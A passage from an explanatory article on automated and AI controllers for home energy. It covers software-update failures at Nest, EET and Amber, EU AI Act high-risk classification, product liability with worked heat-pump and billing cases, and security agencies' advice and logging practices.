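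Accounts differ on how many owners were affected. The Register describes owners in general, while *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) refers to a select few, including a *New York Times* writer whose home went cold. Nest sent out a fix in January, and a spokesman expected it to help the "vast majority" of affected customers, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016). A remote fix can't reach a thermostat with an empty battery, and The Register describes a long process to get the devices working again.

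Releasing the update to progressively larger groups, more than two weeks apart, would have limited the fault to the first group. A bench test of a few hours would have missed it unless someone measured the battery. If the batteries drained steadily over two weeks, they lost about 7% of their charge a day, so the falling level could have triggered a rollback within days, while the thermostats still had power to receive it.

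### Two failures in home batteries, 2025 and 2026

EET makes the SolMate, a small home battery with solar panels. In early February 2025, an update switched off the function that gets the most power out of the panels on about 3% of devices, and their solar production fell to zero. EET's *System Status* (2025) lists the problem on 4 February and a corrective update two days later. After the correction, about 1% of devices still charged their batteries but supplied nothing to the house, and EET suggested moving a switch on the device to another position and back. By 11 February, 99.5% were working normally.

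A first group of 100 SolMates would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault, and an alarm for zero production at midday would have detected it on the first bright day. The correction also needed a staged release, because it left some devices in a state that EET could not explain at first.

Amber's changes to its own software disrupted battery control at least five times between 11 February and 4 March 2026. Four of these failures ended within hours. The other began on 27 February and left some customers with AlphaESS and Neovolt batteries unable to export to the grid until 10 March. Amber doesn't say how many homes were affected or exactly what the cause was. Few suppliers publish a log of their failures, so the count isn't evidence that Amber has more of them than its competitors.

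Commanding one battery of each brand to export on a test bench, and metering the result, would probably have caught the export fault before release. If the fault occurred only in certain homes, comparing commanded and measured export in the first group would have shown it that evening. An alarm for lost communication could easily have missed the fault, because a battery that can't export may still report data and supply the house.

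## Legal duties and who pays for a wrong decision

A rollback can't repair a burst heat exchanger or cancel a month's peak charge, so someone has to pay. Who pays depends mainly on the kind of harm and much less on whether the controller uses AI.

| Rule | Controller in a home | Control of a grid, power station or heating network | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses in electricity and heating supply | Normally exempt | Applies if the AI has a safety function and the operator is officially critical | From 2 December 2027 |
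| EU AI Act: safety components of regulated products | Depends on the device | Depends on the equipment | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies if residents talk or write to it | Applies if people talk or write to it | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU product liability | Applies to injuries and damage to private property | The same | Products supplied after 9 December 2026 |
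| Security agencies' advice on AI in industrial control | Voluntary, and written for other users | Voluntary | Published December 2025 |

Other duties apply with or without AI, including those under Germany's section 14a and Britain's regulations for home charge points, which require a random start delay. A company that sells connected devices in the EU must also check the Cyber Resilience Act, and one that trades its customers' flexibility must check REMIT, the EU regulation against abuse of wholesale energy markets.

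### Is a home controller "high-risk"?

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, where a failure could endanger many people at once. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for such safety components.

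The AI must directly protect the infrastructure against damage that could hurt people or property, for example by triggering a safe stop. This excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost, such as a controller that looks for the cheapest hours. A learned safety layer that keeps a house under its grid limit does protect equipment, but mainly the home's own fuse and cables.

The operator must also be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive, and a household isn't one. For heating, only district heating and cooling qualify, so a heat pump in a private house is exempt.

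The electricity list is longer and includes demand response, storage and aggregation (pooling many small devices). A member state could therefore identify the operator of a large virtual power plant as critical. If that operator used AI to disconnect batteries when the grid was in danger, the AI could be high-risk, but the operator's price optimiser probably would not be.

One of the Commission's examples is an AI that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead traders and affect grid stability, but doesn't classify the system as high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. By that reasoning, the rules probably wouldn't cover thousands of home batteries reacting to the same wrong price either.

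The boundary between high-risk and exempt systems is still uncertain. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that AI with no safety purpose can also qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A price optimiser that can freeze a heat pump might meet that test. This changes little in a private home, because the operator still isn't critical, but it could determine whether a large aggregator's system is high-risk. The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile, because software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions appears among both the high-risk and the exempt systems.

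A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into several agents, because the Commission assesses their combined purpose. Having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt the system either.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

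AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws, but only if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) deal with this category. One of those product laws covers radio equipment, so the maker of a wallbox or energy manager with Wi-Fi has to check whether the AI has a safety function and whether the product needs such an assessment.

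### New dates, and a duty that already applies

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for critical infrastructure were due to start. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late.

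A high-risk system put on the market before the date set for it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that updates such a system every month should therefore record whether each release changes the design significantly, and the reasons for that judgment.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of language-model assistants have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an assistant that takes requests such as "car full by seven", but not an optimiser that schedules the battery without conversation. AI-generated text, such as a weekly energy summary, generally needs a machine-readable marking too. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,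 whichever is higher.

### What product liability covers

For most households, the law on defective products matters more than the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Member states had to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026.

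It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive still governs older products, including nearly all the equipment now in homes. A software update may bring an older device under the new rules if it increases the danger and changes the device's performance in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it runs in the energy manager or on a distant server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Examples in the directive include traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. A cloud optimiser that a battery depends on is probably a component too, if the battery's maker supplies it or has agreed to its use.

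Internet access doesn't count as a component, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective. A maker that chooses a poor fail-safe state may therefore have to pay for the resulting damage.

Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

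A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other connected products can affect the product and whether it continues to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a controller able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning in the manual doesn't make a dangerous product safe. Releasing an improved version doesn't by itself prove that the previous one was defective, so companies have less reason to delay a correction.

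Manufacturers can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive doesn't itself require them to supply updates. An owner who negligently fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

The directive covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for business use, and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses.

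### Case one: a frozen heat pump

Suppose a household buys a heat pump and a controller in 2027. On a night at −8 °C, the controller opens the heat pump's smart circuit breaker for six hours to avoid high prices. This also turns off the frost protection, and the heat exchanger bursts. The repair costs €4,000, and leaking water ruins a wooden deck worth €1,500.

If a court finds the controller defective, whether the directive covers damage to the heat pump depends on how the two are related. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. It also excludes damage that a defective component causes to a larger product, if the larger product's maker connected the component or allowed someone else to connect it.

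| Who supplied the controller | Who pays for the heat pump (€4,000) | Who pays for the deck (€1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| An independent company | The controller's maker | The controller's maker |
| The heat pump's maker | Nobody under the directive; the household needs a contract or guarantee claim | The heat pump's maker |
| A partner company, with the heat pump maker's consent | Nobody under the directive; the household needs a contract or guarantee claim | Either maker, and the household can claim the full sum from one of them |

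Offering a technical interface or recommending certain brands doesn't amount to consent. The household may therefore be better off under the directive if the two companies are unconnected, because the heat pump then counts as separate property that the controller damaged.

The installer may be partly to blame because it wired the breaker so that the controller could open it. The household can still claim the full amount from the controller's maker, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

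The household has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be difficult without access to the software, so the directive eases this burden. If the household presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the household shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

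Compensation also covers financial losses that result from covered damage. A house that needs 70 kWh of heat a day uses about 23 kWh of electricity with a heat pump and 70 kWh with plain electric heaters. At 21 cents per kWh, the heaters cost about €9.80 more each day, or €206 over a three-week wait for repairs. The maker of an independent controller would normally owe this sum, although national law determines how courts calculate it.

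A household has a weaker claim when the damage is gradual. If frequent starts ruin a compressor after eight years, the household has to show how much of the wear the controller caused and how much was ordinary ageing. It usually has to begin proceedings within ten years of the product's first supply, and within three years of when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

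### Case two: a bill that is €200 too high

If the controller merely buys electricity at the wrong times, the household has no claim under the directive, even if it loses the same €200. It has to rely on its contract with the company or on national consumer law, both of which the directive leaves in place.

Suppose three winter months cost €200 more than the same months a year earlier. The counterfactual bill shows that a plain rule would also have cost €69.50 more, because the winter was colder. The controller therefore caused the other €130.50. According to its log, €78 of that came from a levy missing from the tariff settings, at about €26 a month as in the earlier example. The remaining €52.50 came from raising the peak by 5 kW in each month.

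If the company maintains the tariff table, the €78 results from its mistake. If the customer entered the levy, a court might ask whether the instructions were clear and whether the software should have flagged a value of zero.

Whether the company owes the €52.50 peak charge depends more on what it promised. A promise to minimise the electricity bill covers it, but a promise to charge the car at the lowest market price may not. If the customer caused one of the three peaks by pressing "charge now" while the cooker was on, the company's share falls by €17.50, to €113.

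The contract should therefore specify the baseline and who keeps the tariff settings up to date. A company can't use the contract to exclude its liability under the directive for injury or property damage. Whether it can limit refunds for a high bill depends on contract and consumer law.

A faulty tariff table could cost customers in 10,000 homes €200 each, or €2 million in total. Few people would go to court alone over €200, but national law may let them bring a joint claim.

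### Official advice on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators of critical infrastructure advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with agencies from six other countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Following the advice is voluntary, even for those operators.

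The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent false information. This is another reason for a home system to have a validator check every schedule.

The agencies also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. This is hard to apply in a house where the safety layer makes 17,280 checks a day, many of them while the residents are asleep. Other parts of the advice suit homes better, such as fixed safety thresholds, a second sensor, and a return to conventional control when the AI's output falls below a set standard.

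Operators should also avoid giving an AI system permanent access to the control network. The home's energy manager can fetch the cloud optimiser's schedule and check it, so the optimiser needs no direct connection to the devices.

Buyers can use the agencies' recommendations for contracts with suppliers. A supplier should disclose which functions use AI, let the operator turn them off, and report any sign that the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

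The advice could still matter in court. Some countries let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be difficult to argue if a language model made an unsafe decision after nine security agencies had publicly warned against using one for such decisions.

### Records that show who was responsible

Each record should answer a question that the parties are likely to dispute.

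| Question | Record | Whose mistake it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the controller request? | Command, time, expiry and sender | The controller's maker, or another program |
| Which version made the decision? | Release number covering code, model, prompt and tariff data; device firmware version | The company that supplied the change |
| What information did it have? | Prices, forecasts and measurements, with their source and age | A data provider, or whoever maintains the sensor |
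| Did the safety layer intervene? | Requested command, command sent and limit applied | The safety layer's developer, or the installer who set the limit |
| What did the equipment do? | Device's reply, stored setpoint, measured power and temperature | The device's maker |
| What had the customer agreed to? | Consent, settings and manual commands, with the date and author of each change; updates offered and declined | The customer or installer, or a company that exceeded its permission |

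In the heat pump case, the log might show that the controller opened the breaker at 01:00 even though its own data showed an outdoor temperature of −8 °C. If the safety layer had no rule against this and measured power then stayed at zero until 07:00, the controller is the likely cause. If the controller had only lowered the water temperature, and power was lost at 02:10 without any command, the breaker or the heat pump is the more likely cause.

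CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify the AI separately from users and other machines. If a language-model agent uses the resident's account, its commands look like the resident's own, and the company could wrongly blame the resident for them.

The record of consent also needs more detail than a box ticked at installation. A customer who allowed the controller to shift car charging hasn't necessarily allowed it to sell energy from the battery's reserve. The record should contain the wording the customer saw, the limits in force at the time and any later withdrawal of consent.

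A company can disclose only the evidence it has, but it gains little by keeping no records, because without a log it will struggle to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. Deleting everything after a year is also risky, because claims can arise up to ten years after a product is first supplied, and later for some slow-developing injuries.

Keeping five-second data for ten years is expensive. At 100 bytes per record, they take up about 6.3 GB per home, or 630 TB for 100,000 homes. Quarter-hourly records take up only 35 MB per home over the same period. A company could keep these for ten years, together with every command, settings change and safety-layer correction, and delete the five-second data after a few weeks. If there is an alarm or complaint, the company should stop deleting the detailed data for that home.

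Even quarter-hourly readings can reveal when people are at home, and the directive leaves data-protection law unchanged. The company therefore needs a reason to hold each type of record and a date for deleting it.
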